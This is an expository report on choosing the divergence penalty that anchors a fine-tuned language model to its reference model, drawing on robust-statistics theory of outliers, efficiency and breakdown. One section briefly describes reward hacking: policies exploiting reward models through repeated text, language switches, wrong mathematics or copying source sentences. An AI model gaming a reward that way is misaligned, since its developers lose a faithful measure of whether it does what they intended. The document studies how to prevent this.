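# Choosing the divergence that anchors a model to its reference: lessons from robust statistics

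## What it means to anchor a model to a reference

Developers usually train a language model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. In later stages, developers adjust it to follow instructions, score well on some measure of quality, or lose knowledge it should not have. Each later stage can damage what the earlier ones built. To limit the damage, developers usually keep a fixed copy of the model from before the stage, called the reference model, and add a penalty, called the anchor, to the training objective. The penalty grows as the model departs from the reference.

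Anchoring a model to a reference requires a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Nearly everyone uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, but statisticians have many such measures and have known for decades that they differ greatly in how sensitive they are to extreme observations.

### The objective

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, so for any prompt x the model defines a distribution over responses y. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy and written π(y|x). The reference model is another policy, π_ref(y|x), which stays fixed.

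In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and outputs a score r(x, y). Training then looks for the policy that maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β · D(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over the training prompts and over responses that the policy itself generates. D is a divergence, zero when the two models agree, and β sets how much extra reward it takes to justify one unit of drift.

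Nobody computes D in full, since the sum would run over every possible response. With the usual KL penalty, the training program samples a response and subtracts β log(π/π_ref) from its reward. Over many samples, the amount subtracted averages to β times the divergence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the common arrangement, which applies the penalty to each token separately and gives the reward once, at the end of the response. The penalty on a single response can be negative, though its expected value cannot. For example, it subtracts 0.69β from the reward of a response that has become twice as likely as it was under the reference, and adds 0.69β to the reward of one that has become half as likely.

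β is a looser control than it looks. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference. In some experiments they therefore fixed a target distance and let the program raise or lower β by up to 2% per update to reach it. Anyone comparing two divergences faces a worse version of this problem, because the same β attached to different divergences does not even express the same exchange rate.

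Direct preference optimization (DPO) builds the same penalty into a supervised loss. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a set of prompts, each with a response y_w that a person preferred and a response y_l that the person rejected. The standard model of such choices, the Bradley–Terry model, puts the probability of preferring y_w at σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ is the logistic function. Under a KL anchor, the best policy for a given reward satisfies r = β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels in the difference. So the log-ratios can stand in for the rewards, and the loss becomes

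−log σ( β log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] ).

This needs no reward model and no sampling during training. It also has no visible penalty term, but β still governs drift. To express a 90% preference for y_w, the policy must raise y_w relative to y_l by a factor of 9^(1/β) over the reference. That is a factor of 9 at β = 1 and about 3.5 billion at β = 0.1. (These are probabilities of whole responses, so small changes to many tokens can add up to such a factor.)

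Unlearning has a similar structure but uses different terms. It aims to remove particular knowledge, such as private data, from a trained model without retraining from scratch. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from 200 invented authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each. The model must forget the material on 2, 10 or 20 authors, called the forget set, and keep the rest, called the retain set. As *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) explains, most methods minimize a weighted sum of a forget loss and a retain loss. The simplest forget loss, gradient ascent, lowers the probability of the unwanted answers without limit, and when used alone it leaves the model unusable for open-ended tasks.

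Only some retain losses are anchors. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) describes gradient difference, a method that trains the model on the correct answers in the retain set without using the reference. Maini and colleagues also tested a retain loss that compares the model's output distribution with the original model's. This loss is an anchor, and its weight plays the role of β. It acts on the retain set, where nobody wants the model to change, whereas the RLHF anchor acts on the same prompts where the reward pulls the policy away from the reference.

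### A family of divergences

An f-divergence starts from the density ratio u = π/π_ref of each response. It passes u through a convex function f with f(1) = 0, called the generator, and averages the result over the reference:

D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y) · f(u(y)).

Convexity guarantees that the total is never negative. Sason and Verdú (2015), in *f-Divergence Inequalities*, give the generators of the common cases and a simple ceiling: the divergence never exceeds f(0) plus the limit of f(u)/u as u grows. The f(0) part concerns responses that the policy has dropped, and the limit concerns responses that the reference never gave. If both are finite, the divergence is bounded. With natural logarithms, six members of the family look like this:

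| Divergence | Generator f(u) | Derivative f′(u) | Bounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref) | u log u | log u + 1 | No |
| Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π) | −log u | −1/u | No |
| χ² from the reference | (u − 1)² | 2(u − 1) | No |
| Hellinger distance, squared | ½(√u − 1)² | ½(1 − 1/√u) | Yes, by 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½[u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2)] | ½ log(2u/(u + 1)) | Yes, by log 2 ≈ 0.69 |
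| Total variation | ½ · abs(u − 1) | ½ for u > 1, −½ for u < 1 | Yes, by 1 |

Published versions of these formulas differ in scale. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) and *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) both omit the ½ from Jensen–Shannon, which doubles the divergence and so has the same effect as doubling β. Adding any multiple of (u − 1) to the generator f shifts f′ by a constant but leaves the divergence unchanged, so the "+ 1" in the top row is arbitrary.

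The direction of the KL divergence causes more confusion. In this report, forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the fixed distribution, and reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), averages over the policy's own samples. Wang and colleagues use the terms this way. So do Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, except that their fixed distribution is a target for the policy to match. Some general treatments of f-divergences instead use "reverse" for −log u, which is the forward KL here. The formula itself can also be reversed. *CALIBURN* (2026), a paper on unlearning, cites Maini and colleagues for a retain loss of KL(π‖π_ref), but they put the original model first, so theirs is a forward KL. Checking which distribution the average is taken over is safer than trusting the label.

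### Three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After training, the policy gives them 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so the density ratios are ½, 1 and 4.

- Reverse KL: 0.3 log ½ + 0.3 log 1 + 0.4 log 4 = 0.35.
- Forward KL: 0.6 log 2 + 0.3 log 1 + 0.1 log ¼ = 0.28.
- χ²: 0.6 × (½ − 1)² + 0 + 0.1 × (4 − 1)² = 0.15 + 0.90 = 1.05.
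- Squared Hellinger: 1 − (√0.18 + √0.09 + √0.04) = 0.076. The distance itself is the square root, 0.28.
- Jensen–Shannon: the midpoint of the two distributions is 0.45, 0.3 and 0.25. The policy's KL to it is 0.066 and the reference's is 0.081, and their average is 0.074.
- Total variation: ½ × (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.30.

If we instead make C a response that the reference would hardly ever give, its reference probability falls to 0.001 and B's rises to 0.399 to compensate. The policy doesn't change, so the density ratio of C is now 400.

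| Divergence | Reference gives C 0.1 | Reference gives C 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.35 | 2.10 |
| Forward KL | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| χ² | 1.05 | 159.4 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.076 | 0.21 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.074 | 0.16 |
| Total variation | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The χ²-divergence has grown about 150-fold, reverse KL sixfold, and total variation by a third. Suppose that in training C earns a reward of 1, the others earn nothing, and β = 0.1. Moving from the second reference to the policy then raises the average reward by 0.40. A reverse-KL anchor imposes a penalty of 0.21, which is less than the gain, so the move is worthwhile. A χ² anchor imposes a penalty of 15.9, which far exceeds the gain. The total variation penalty is only 0.04, and it would be almost the same if C were a million times rarer under the reference.

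### Fit term and anchor

A divergence can enter training in two places, the fit term and the anchor. In the fit term, it compares the model with data or another target the model should match. Ordinary supervised training does this, because maximizing the likelihood of the training examples amounts to minimizing KL(data‖model). In the anchor, the divergence compares the model with the reference, which the model should not match exactly because training would then have no purpose.

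RLHF involves two divergences. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that maximizing reward minus β·KL(π‖π_ref) is equivalent to minimizing a different reverse KL, from the policy to a target distribution, which is the reference reweighted toward high reward. The penalty helps define the target, and the second KL measures how well the policy approximates it.

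Changing the divergence that pulls a policy toward a target is a different experiment from changing the one that anchors it to a reference. Go and colleagues held the target fixed and varied the divergence that brings the policy toward it. If the model can reproduce the target exactly, all their divergences have the same optimum, and the choice matters only because real models fall short of the target and because training takes a different route. Wang and colleagues varied the anchor, which moves the optimum, so even a perfectly flexible model with unlimited training would end up somewhere else. Both papers align language models with f-divergences and test Jensen–Shannon, so a reader can easily mistake a result from one for evidence about the other. Wu and colleagues, who analyse the anchor, do note that Go and colleagues work with a different divergence. Singh and colleagues use Jensen–Shannon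 for both. Their forget loss pulls the model's output toward a fixed string such as "No idea", and their retain loss keeps it near the original model's output. A good result for the combined method is therefore weak evidence about the anchor alone.

Classical robust statistics is about the fit term. It assumes that a small part of the data is wrong and looks for estimates that the bad points cannot change much. An extreme density ratio in an anchor, by contrast, reflects the model's own behaviour rather than an error in the data. The model has given a response that the reference would almost never have given, which may be exactly what the penalty is meant to prevent. The insensitivity to extremes that is desirable in an estimator could well be a fault in an anchor, so the theorems on robustness do not carry over just because the formulas are the same.

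### Two harms, and the origin of the default

One of the two things an anchor is supposed to prevent is reward hacking, where the policy scores well on the measured reward without doing what its developers wanted. A reward model learns from a limited range of responses, so its scores outside that range deserve little trust. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) say one reason for the KL penalty is to keep the policy's outputs from straying too far from those the reward model was trained on. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists examples of reward hacking, including repeated text, sudden switches of language and plausible-looking mathematics with wildly wrong answers. An anchor doesn't always prevent such failures. Even with the KL penalty, the summarization models of Ziegler and colleagues learned to copy whole sentences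 from the source, possibly because the human raters relied on quick checks that copying satisfies.

The other harm is forgetting, where the model loses abilities, knowledge or safe behaviour that the reference had and that training was not meant to change. Forgetting also includes losing variety in responses. Korbak and colleagues point out that even a flawless reward does not prevent this loss of variety, since pure reward maximization puts all the probability on the highest-scoring response.

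The two harms roughly correspond to opposite extremes of the density ratio u. Hacked responses tend to be ones that the reference rarely gave, so u is large. Forgotten responses were once common and have become rare, so u is near zero. A divergence can penalize one extreme heavily and barely penalize the other. If the policy in the first example stops giving C and splits C's probability between A and B in proportion to their own probabilities, forward KL is infinite, while reverse KL is only 0.11. The correspondence is rough because an RLHF anchor measures drift only on the training prompts, and a model can lose abilities that those prompts don't test.

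The use of reverse KL as an anchor comes from control theory. In KL control, a branch of stochastic optimal control, an agent maximizes reward but is penalized for diverging from a prior policy. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied this idea to networks that generate sequences. They trained a recurrent network on data, kept a fixed copy as the prior, and then used reinforcement learning to make the network write melodies that followed rules of music theory, or strings that described valid drug-like molecules. Because hand-made rewards are often incomplete, they wanted the network to retain what it had learned from data. They also tried a simpler scheme that just added the prior's log-probability to the reward, but its optimal policy always picks the same token in the same situation. The KL version also includes a term for the policy's entropy, which keeps its output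 varied.

Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from Jaques and colleagues and applied it to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Stiennon and colleagues used it the following year on models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, and DPO's loss is derived from an objective that includes it. In 2023 Wang and colleagues called reverse KL "a default choice", and Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use it as of 2026.

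Most of the reasons given for a reverse KL penalty are reasons to stay near the reference by some measure, not necessarily reverse KL. Keeping the policy where the reward model is accurate, or keeping its text coherent, would justify a χ² or Jensen–Shannon penalty just as well. The entropy term is more specific to reverse KL, as is the convenience of estimating the penalty by averaging log-probability differences over the policy's own samples. None of these reasons depends on how fast the penalty should grow when a few density ratios become extreme.

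## Statistical theorems on outliers, efficiency and breakdown

The theorems of robust statistics concern divergences used as fit terms. Statisticians began comparing these divergences in the 1970s by how they respond to extreme density ratios.

### Fitting a model by minimum distance

Suppose a statistician has a sample and a family of candidate distributions m_θ, one for each value of a parameter θ. The sample defines a distribution q, which gives each value a probability equal to its share of the observations. Minimum-distance estimation picks the θ that brings m_θ closest to q under a chosen divergence. Since q stays fixed while m_θ varies, q corresponds to the reference in an anchor.

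With KL(q‖m_θ) as the divergence, this procedure is maximum likelihood, the same equivalence that holds for ordinary supervised training. The reason is that the divergence splits into two sums,

KL(q ‖ m_θ) = Σ q(x) log q(x) − Σ q(x) log m_θ(x),

and θ appears only in the second, which is the average log-probability of the observations. Making the divergence as small as possible therefore means making the observations as probable as possible. *Asymptotic breakdown point analysis of the minimum density power divergence estimator* (2025) places maximum likelihood in one large class with the estimators that minimize Pearson's χ², the Hellinger distance and the squared difference of densities. It labels the Hellinger estimator robust and maximum likelihood non-robust.

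Suppose we fit a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and unknown mean μ to ten measurements: −1.2, −0.8, −0.5, −0.2, 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The log-density of a point x is −½(x − μ)² plus a constant, so maximum likelihood minimizes the sum of squared errors, and the estimate is the average, which is 0. If someone types 9 instead of 0.9, the average becomes 0.81, higher than all nine correct measurements. If they type 90, it becomes 8.91. Every extra unit in the bad value moves the estimate by a tenth of a unit, with no limit. The median is 0.05 in all three cases.

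A normal distribution centred at 0 has a density of about 10⁻¹⁸ at the point 9. The KL divergence includes minus the logarithm of that density, weighted by a tenth. Shifting the model toward 9 reduces this term by more than it raises the sum of the other nine, until the model's centre reaches 0.81.

### Three ways to judge an estimator

Efficiency measures how precise an estimator is when the model is correct. Under standard conditions, maximum likelihood then has the smallest variance that a well-behaved estimator can reach in large samples. The efficiency of any other estimator is the variance of maximum likelihood divided by its own. For the mean of a normal distribution, the median has an efficiency of 0.64, so a median of 100 observations is about as precise as an average of 64.

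The influence function measures the effect of a tiny amount of contamination on an estimate. *Dual divergence estimators and tests* (Toma and Broniatowski, 2009) defines it by mixing a fraction ε of bad data, all at a single point y, into the true distribution. The influence of y is the resulting change in the estimate divided by ε, in the limit as ε goes to zero. For the average, it is y − μ, where μ is the true mean, and it has no upper bound. For the median of a standard normal distribution, it never exceeds about 1.25.

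The influence function of maximum likelihood is proportional to the score, the derivative of log m_θ(y) with respect to θ. Toma and Broniatowski note that the score is unbounded for most models. The Cauchy distribution is an exception because its tails are so heavy that the score falls back toward zero for distant observations. They recommend maximum likelihood for this model because it is both efficient and robust. How sensitive the KL fit is to outliers therefore depends on the model's tails as well as on the divergence.

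The breakdown point concerns large amounts of contamination. Roy, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Asymptotic Breakdown Point Analysis for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators*, describe it as the smallest share of observations whose replacement can change the estimate arbitrarily. A single bad value can do this to an average, so its breakdown point is zero in large samples. The median's is ½, the highest value their definition allows. An estimate of spread can break down by growing without limit or by collapsing to zero.

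### Minimum Hellinger distance

The median is robust but loses a third of its efficiency. Beran (1977), in *Minimum Hellinger Distance Estimates for Parametric Models*, showed that a robust estimator can avoid such a loss, which for a time had seemed unavoidable. If the model is correct, the estimator that minimizes the Hellinger distance is as precise in large samples as maximum likelihood. If the model is slightly wrong, the estimator is minimax robust, which means it minimizes the worst-case error over all distributions within a small Hellinger distance of the model.

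A Hellinger neighbourhood includes distributions with gross errors, provided the errors are rare. Replacing a fraction ε of any distribution changes it by a squared Hellinger distance of at most 1 − √(1 − ε). For 1% contamination this is 0.005, a distance of 0.07, however extreme the bad values are. The KL divergence from the contaminated distribution to the model has no such bound. However, a Hellinger neighbourhood does not allow for rounding, as Beran acknowledged in a later paper, *Efficient Robust Estimates in Parametric Models*. Rounded measurements have a discrete distribution, which is at the maximum Hellinger distance from any continuous distribution, even if rounding moved each measurement by only a thousandth of a unit.

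David Donoho and Richard Liu generalized the robustness result in a 1988 paper on what they called the "automatic" robustness of minimum-distance methods. Their argument applies to any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. If contamination has moved the data no further than ε from the true model, the fitted model is also within ε of the data, because it is the closest model to them. The fitted model is therefore within 2ε of the true one. No method can guarantee much better, because two models 2ε apart may have a distribution halfway between them that could have come from either. Donoho and Liu concluded that a minimum-distance estimator is at most twice as sensitive to this kind of contamination as the best estimator that is right when the model is right. With the Hellinger distance, the minimum-distance estimator is itself the least sensitive of these estimators.

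The remaining step is to find how far θ can move when the model moves by 2ε, which the modulus of continuity measures. *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* (2023) traces this tool to Donoho and Liu and uses it to prove limits on what any estimator can achieve.

The theorem covers only contamination that is small when measured by the distance the method minimizes. It also requires the triangle inequality, which the Hellinger distance, total variation and the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence satisfy but the KL and χ² divergences do not.

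An automatically robust estimator can still perform badly. Donoho and Liu (1988), in *Pathologies of some Minimum Distance Estimators*, studied the same normal-mean problem and found that minimizing total variation can produce estimates that have very large variances or that fail to converge to the right answer as the data grows. This can happen at distributions arbitrarily close to the model. Four other distances, including the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, can fail in the same way. Hilbertian distances, which have the geometry of ordinary Euclidean space, did not seem to have this problem. The Hellinger distance is Hilbertian because it is, up to a constant, the Euclidean distance between the square roots of the probabilities.

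A bounded divergence can limit the effect of outliers and still give an unstable answer. Total variation, for example, adds up absolute differences, like measuring a walk along a grid of city streets. In straight-line distance, the nearest point to (1, 0) on the diagonal line through (0, 0) and (1, 1) is (½, ½). In grid distance, every point on the diagonal between (0, 0) and (1, 1) is exactly one block away, so a tiny change can move the nearest point from one end to the other.

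### The residual adjustment function

Beran's minimum Hellinger estimator puzzled anyone who judged robustness by the influence function, because when the model is correct, it has exactly the same influence function as maximum likelihood. *Influence Function Analysis of the Restricted Minimum Divergence Estimators* (2014) derives this for all f-divergences with a smooth generator, which statisticians call disparities. The paper observes that the function is unbounded for most common models, so by that test the Hellinger estimator is as fragile as the average.

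*Efficiency Versus Robustness* (Lindsay, 1994) showed that the influence function is a faulty test of robustness because it takes the limit of vanishing contamination before it considers extreme points. Suppose the model gives a value y a probability of one in a million, and a fraction ε of the data is added at y. If ε is far smaller than one in a million, the ratio of data to model hardly changes, and all smooth divergences behave alike when that ratio is close to 1. With a realistic ε of 1%, the data at y exceed the model's prediction ten-thousandfold, and the divergences behave very differently.

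Lindsay's replacement starts from the Pearson residual, δ(x) = q(x)/m_θ(x) − 1. It is 0 where data and model agree and large at an outlier. It cannot fall below −1, the value where the model predicts observations and the data have none. A disparity has the form Σ m_θ(x) G(δ(x)), where G is convex; this is the f-divergence of the previous section with f(u) = G(u − 1). To find the best θ, differentiate. A change in θ changes m_θ(x) by the gradient ∇m_θ(x) and changes δ by −(1 + δ)∇m_θ/m_θ. The derivative of each term is then [G(δ) − (1 + δ)G′(δ)]∇m_θ, and at the minimum the terms must cancel:

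Σ A(δ(x)) ∇m_θ(x) = 0, with A(δ) = (1 + δ)G′(δ) − G(δ).

A is the residual adjustment function. Everything that distinguishes one disparity from another is in it. Adding a constant to A makes no difference, because probabilities sum to one and their gradients therefore sum to zero. Multiplying A by a positive constant makes no difference either. Basu and Lindsay (1994), in *Minimum Disparity Estimation for Continuous Models*, use this freedom to set A(0) = 0 and A′(0) = 1, so that all the functions agree for small residuals. Five cases follow directly:

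- Maximum likelihood has G = (1 + δ) log(1 + δ) and G′ = log(1 + δ) + 1. The logarithms cancel, leaving A = 1 + δ, or δ after centring.
- For the Hellinger distance, G = 2(√(1 + δ) − 1)² and G′ = 2 − 2/√(1 + δ), so A = 2(√(1 + δ) − 1).
- Swapping the arguments of the KL divergence, to KL(m_θ‖q), gives G = −log(1 + δ) and G′ = −1/(1 + δ). After centring, A = log(1 + δ).
- Pearson's χ² divides each squared difference by the model's probability. Here G = δ²/2 and G′ = δ, so A = δ(1 + δ) − δ²/2 = δ + δ²/2.
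- Neyman's χ² divides by the data's share instead. Then G = δ²/(2(1 + δ)) and G′ = ½(1 − 1/(1 + δ)²), which gives A = δ/(1 + δ).

The same formula applied to the Jensen–Shannon divergence gives 2 log(1 + δ/2). In the table, δ = 99 means a value occurs a hundred times as often as the model predicts, and δ = −1 means a value never occurs.

| Divergence | A(δ) | A(99) | A(−1) | Curvature A″(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
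| Pearson χ² | δ + δ²/2 | 4,999.5 | −½ | 1 |
| KL(q‖m_θ), maximum likelihood | δ | 99 | −1 | 0 |
| Hellinger | 2(√(1 + δ) − 1) | 18 | −2 | −½ |
| Jensen–Shannon | 2 log(1 + δ/2) | 7.8 | −1.4 | −½ |
| KL(m_θ‖q), arguments swapped | log(1 + δ) | 4.6 | −∞ | −1 |
| Neyman χ² | δ/(1 + δ) | 0.99 | −∞ | −2 |

Lindsay's summary measure is the curvature of A at zero. When it is negative, A bends below the straight line of maximum likelihood, so large residuals count for less. When it is positive, they count for more, which makes a minimum-χ² fit of Pearson's type even more vulnerable to outliers than maximum likelihood. The five divergences derived in the list belong to Cressie and Read's power-divergence family, with index λ equal to 0, −½, −1, 1 and −2 respectively, as *Statistical Distances and Their Role in Robustness* (2016) sets out. Within that family the curvature is λ. *Robust Estimation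 and Inference with Categorical Data* (2024) still builds its estimators on Lindsay's function, for data whose outcomes are categories, as a language model's next tokens are.

Total variation has no curvature. Its A jumps from −½ to ½ as δ passes zero, so only the sign of each residual matters. That fits with the erratic behaviour Donoho and Liu found, since a tiny change in a residual near zero can flip A from one value to the other.

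### What the curvature predicts

Basu and Lindsay worked out the bias that a fraction ε of contamination at y causes, to second order in ε. For the mean of a normal distribution, and for similar one-parameter models, it is roughly

bias ≈ ε (y − μ) [1 + ½ ε A″(0) f₂(y)].

The part before the square brackets is the influence function's prediction and is the same for every disparity. The factor f₂ depends on the model and was positive in every case computed for the normal mean. A negative curvature therefore reduces the bias, and the correction grows fast with y. At one setting of the method, f₂ is 3 at y = 2, 69 at y = 3 and almost 1,800 at y = 4. With 1% contamination at y = 3, the Hellinger distance should cut the bias by about 17%. At y = 4 the correction is larger than the influence function's prediction, so the approximation no longer gives a usable number and shows only that the prediction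 is far off.

Basu and Lindsay checked the prediction by simulation, using 50 samples of 50 observations from a standard normal distribution. Because a sample of continuous data is a set of spikes and the model is a smooth curve, they blurred both with the same kernel, a bell curve whose width they can vary. They then replaced five of the 50 observations in each sample with the value 3. The maximum likelihood estimate rose from 0.00 to 0.31 on average. The Hellinger estimate rose to 0.15 with a kernel of width 0.2 and to 0.26 with width 0.9, since more blurring brings the method closer to maximum likelihood.

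On clean data, the narrower kernel raised the standard deviation by 2% over maximum likelihood. Huber's estimator is a classical robust method that limits how much any one observation can shift the estimate. At the setting with the same bias of 0.15, its standard deviation on clean data was 12% higher than that of maximum likelihood. On contaminated data, Huber's estimator varied slightly less than the Hellinger estimator. These results come from 50 samples of one simple problem, so the small differences are weak evidence.

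Another of their simulations moved the bad value from 3 to 12. The maximum likelihood estimate climbed steadily, but the Hellinger estimate had almost returned to its value on clean data by the time the bad observations reached 7, so an extreme outlier did less harm than a plausible one. This behaviour is called redescending, meaning that an observation's influence falls to zero as it becomes more extreme.

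The estimating equation shows why the Hellinger distance resists outliers and maximum likelihood does not. If a fixed share ε of the data sits at a point y where the model's probability is m, then δ is about ε/m. The gradient ∇m equals m times the score. For maximum likelihood, the contribution of y is (ε/m) × m × score, or ε times the score, which grows without limit as y moves further out. For the Hellinger distance, it is about 2√(ε/m) × m × score = 2√(εm) × score. In a normal model, m shrinks much faster than the score grows, so this product goes to zero. *A Novel Minimum Divergence Approach to Robust Speaker Identification* (2015) points out that the Hellinger A(δ) is unbounded, but it grows only as √δ, which is slow enough for the shrinking gradient to outweigh it. With Pearson's χ², the contribution is about ε²/(2m) times the score, which grows even faster than under maximum likelihood.

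The growth of A at large δ also determines the breakdown point, which Lindsay proved is 50% for methods of this kind. Roy and colleagues review related results. For the location and spread of data in several dimensions, Tamura and Boos found in 1986 that the minimum Hellinger estimator withstands at least 25% contamination, and Toma raised the figure to 50% in 2008. The older M-estimators, which include Huber's, do worse as the dimension p grows. Their breakdown point cannot exceed 1/(p + 1), or 1% in 99 dimensions, if their estimates are to transform properly when the axes are rescaled or rotated. Roy and colleagues also derive lower bounds on the breakdown point that do not depend on the dimension, for a broad family that contains the power divergences.

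These theorems assume that the contamination moves away until it no longer overlaps with any plausible model. They guarantee that the estimate stays bounded, but not that it is close to the truth. The Hellinger estimates with a bias of 0.15 to 0.26 came from methods with excellent breakdown points, at only 10% contamination.

### The inlier problem

Every method in the table that reacts less strongly than maximum likelihood to outliers reacts more strongly to inliers, the places where the data fall short of what the model predicts. In the column for δ = −1, an empty cell counts twice as much under the Hellinger distance as under maximum likelihood, half as much under Pearson's χ², and infinitely under the swapped KL divergence and Neyman's χ². *Hellinger Distance and Bayesian Non-Parametrics* (2013) makes the same observation about the Hellinger generator, which is flat for large ratios of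 data to model and steep for small ones.

Empty cells are common in small samples even when nothing is wrong. Suppose a biased coin is tossed twice, and this is repeated four times. Two of the pairs contain no heads, two contain one head, and none contains two. With 2 heads in 8 tosses, the maximum likelihood estimate of the probability of heads is 0.25. That coin would produce two heads in one pair out of 16 on average, so their absence from four pairs means very little. The minimum Hellinger estimate still drops to 0.21, because it gives the empty cell extra weight. The Jensen–Shannon estimate is 0.23, while Pearson's χ² gives a higher value of 0.28. The swapped KL divergence is infinite for any coin that can land heads, since such a coin could produce two heads. Its estimate is therefore zero, even though half of the pairs contained a head.

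Ghosh and Basu (2017), in *Improvements in the Small Sample Efficiency of the Minimum S-Divergence Estimators*, trace the poor performance of many robust estimators in small samples to empty cells, which are possible values that no observation takes. In simulations with Poisson counts, the error of the Hellinger and swapped-KL methods, after scaling for sample size, rose sharply as the samples became smaller. It rose more when the Poisson mean was high, because the same number of observations was then spread over more cells and left more of them empty. The theorems that prove full efficiency apply in the limit of infinitely large samples, so they don't account for this added error.

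Their remedy keeps the divergence unchanged wherever there are data and replaces the weight of the empty cells with a chosen constant. They prove that in large samples this changes neither the efficiency nor the distribution of the estimates, because under a correct model the empty cells eventually disappear. In small samples it recovered much of the lost precision. The responses to outliers and to empty cells can therefore be set separately in practice, although a single smooth formula usually determines both. This will matter for a drift penalty because, if the reference takes the place of the data, a response that only the policy gives is an empty cell, and therefore an inlier.

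### The density power divergence

Hellinger estimation has a practical drawback for continuous data, which is the need to smooth. Basu, Harris, Hjort and Jones avoided it in 1998 with the density power divergence. Writing q for the data and m for the model, Roy and colleagues give it as

∫ [ m^(1+α) − (1 + 1/α) q m^α + (1/α) q^(1+α) ],

where α > 0 is a tuning parameter. As α approaches zero this becomes KL(q‖m), and at α = 1 it is the integral of (q − m)². The last term does not involve the model. In the middle term the data enter only through an average of m^α, which a program can compute directly from the observations. The density power divergence isn't an f-divergence, since it depends on the model's density as well as on the ratio of data to model.

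Differentiating the objective shows that each observation contributes its score multiplied by m^α, rather than the score alone as in maximum likelihood, so observations that are improbable under the model lose weight. For a normal mean with known standard deviation 1, the estimate is a weighted average with weights exp(−α(x − μ)²/2). In the earlier example, where 0.9 was mistyped as 9, α = 0.5 gives the mistyped point a weight of about one in a billion. The error moves the estimate from 0.03 to −0.08, whereas it moves the ordinary average from 0 to 0.81.

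This kind of robustness costs efficiency at the first order, unlike Hellinger estimation. For a normal mean the efficiency is

(1 + α²/(1 + 2α))^(−3/2).

| α | Efficiency | Weight of a point 3 standard deviations out | Largest possible influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Unlimited |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.21 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 1.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 1.72 |

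At α = 0.1, the estimator already has a bounded influence function and loses only about 1% of the efficiency of maximum likelihood. At α = 1 the loss is 35%, about the same as for the median. The last column follows from the influence function, which for this problem is (1 + α)^(3/2) (y − μ) exp(−α(y − μ)²/2). Its peak is lowest at α = 0.5. Above that value, the estimator continues to lose efficiency and also becomes more sensitive to the worst-placed single observation, though it discards distant ones sooner. Roy and colleagues report that practitioners generally avoid values above 1 because the efficiency becomes unacceptably low.

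### The γ-divergence and heavy contamination

The density power estimator is redescending for a normal mean, but generally not for other parameters. If a share ε of the data is so far away that m^α is practically zero there, the middle term of the formula is multiplied by 1 − ε, but the first term is unchanged. This imbalance has no effect when the only parameter is the mean of a normal distribution, because the first term is then the same for every candidate. When the parameter is the standard deviation, the imbalance biases the estimate by an amount that depends on ε. With a true standard deviation of 1, α = 1 and 20% of the data infinitely far away, the estimate is 1.18.

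The γ-divergence repairs this by taking logarithms. Leaving out a term that does not involve the model, *Robust and sparse Gaussian graphical modeling under cell-wise contamination* (2018) writes it as

−(1/γ) log ∫ q m^γ + (1/(1 + γ)) log ∫ m^(1+γ).

The logarithm now turns the factor 1 − ε into an added constant, −(1/γ) log(1 − ε). The constant doesn't affect which model is closest, so the estimate is the one the clean data alone would give, which is 1.00 in the example. This works only if ∫ h m^γ, where h is the distribution of the bad data, is close to zero for every model m under consideration.

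According to *Robust mislabel logistic regression without modeling mislabel probabilities* (2016), Jones and co-authors introduced the γ-divergence in 2001 under another name, and Fujisawa and Eguchi gave it its current name in 2008. Fujisawa and Eguchi also showed that it keeps the bias small even under heavy contamination. *On default priors for robust Bayesian estimation with divergences* (2020) explains that this needed a separate proof because the influence function approximates the bias only when the proportion of contaminated data, ε, is small. A bounded influence function therefore does not guarantee a small bias when a fifth of the data is contaminated.

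In *A Unified Representation of Density-Power-Based Divergences Reducible to M-Estimation*, Kobayashi (2025) defined a large family that includes the density power divergence, the γ-divergence and several hybrids between them. Under his conditions, all its members have bounded influence functions when the tuning parameter is positive. In general, only the γ-divergence is redescending. Kanamori and Fujisawa (2014), in *Affine Invariant Divergences associated with Composite Scores and its Applications*, had earlier placed the density power divergence and the γ-divergence in the Hölder family, from which the preference-optimization method Hölder-DPO takes its name. The defining property of the Hölder family is that its estimates do not depend on the units of measurement.

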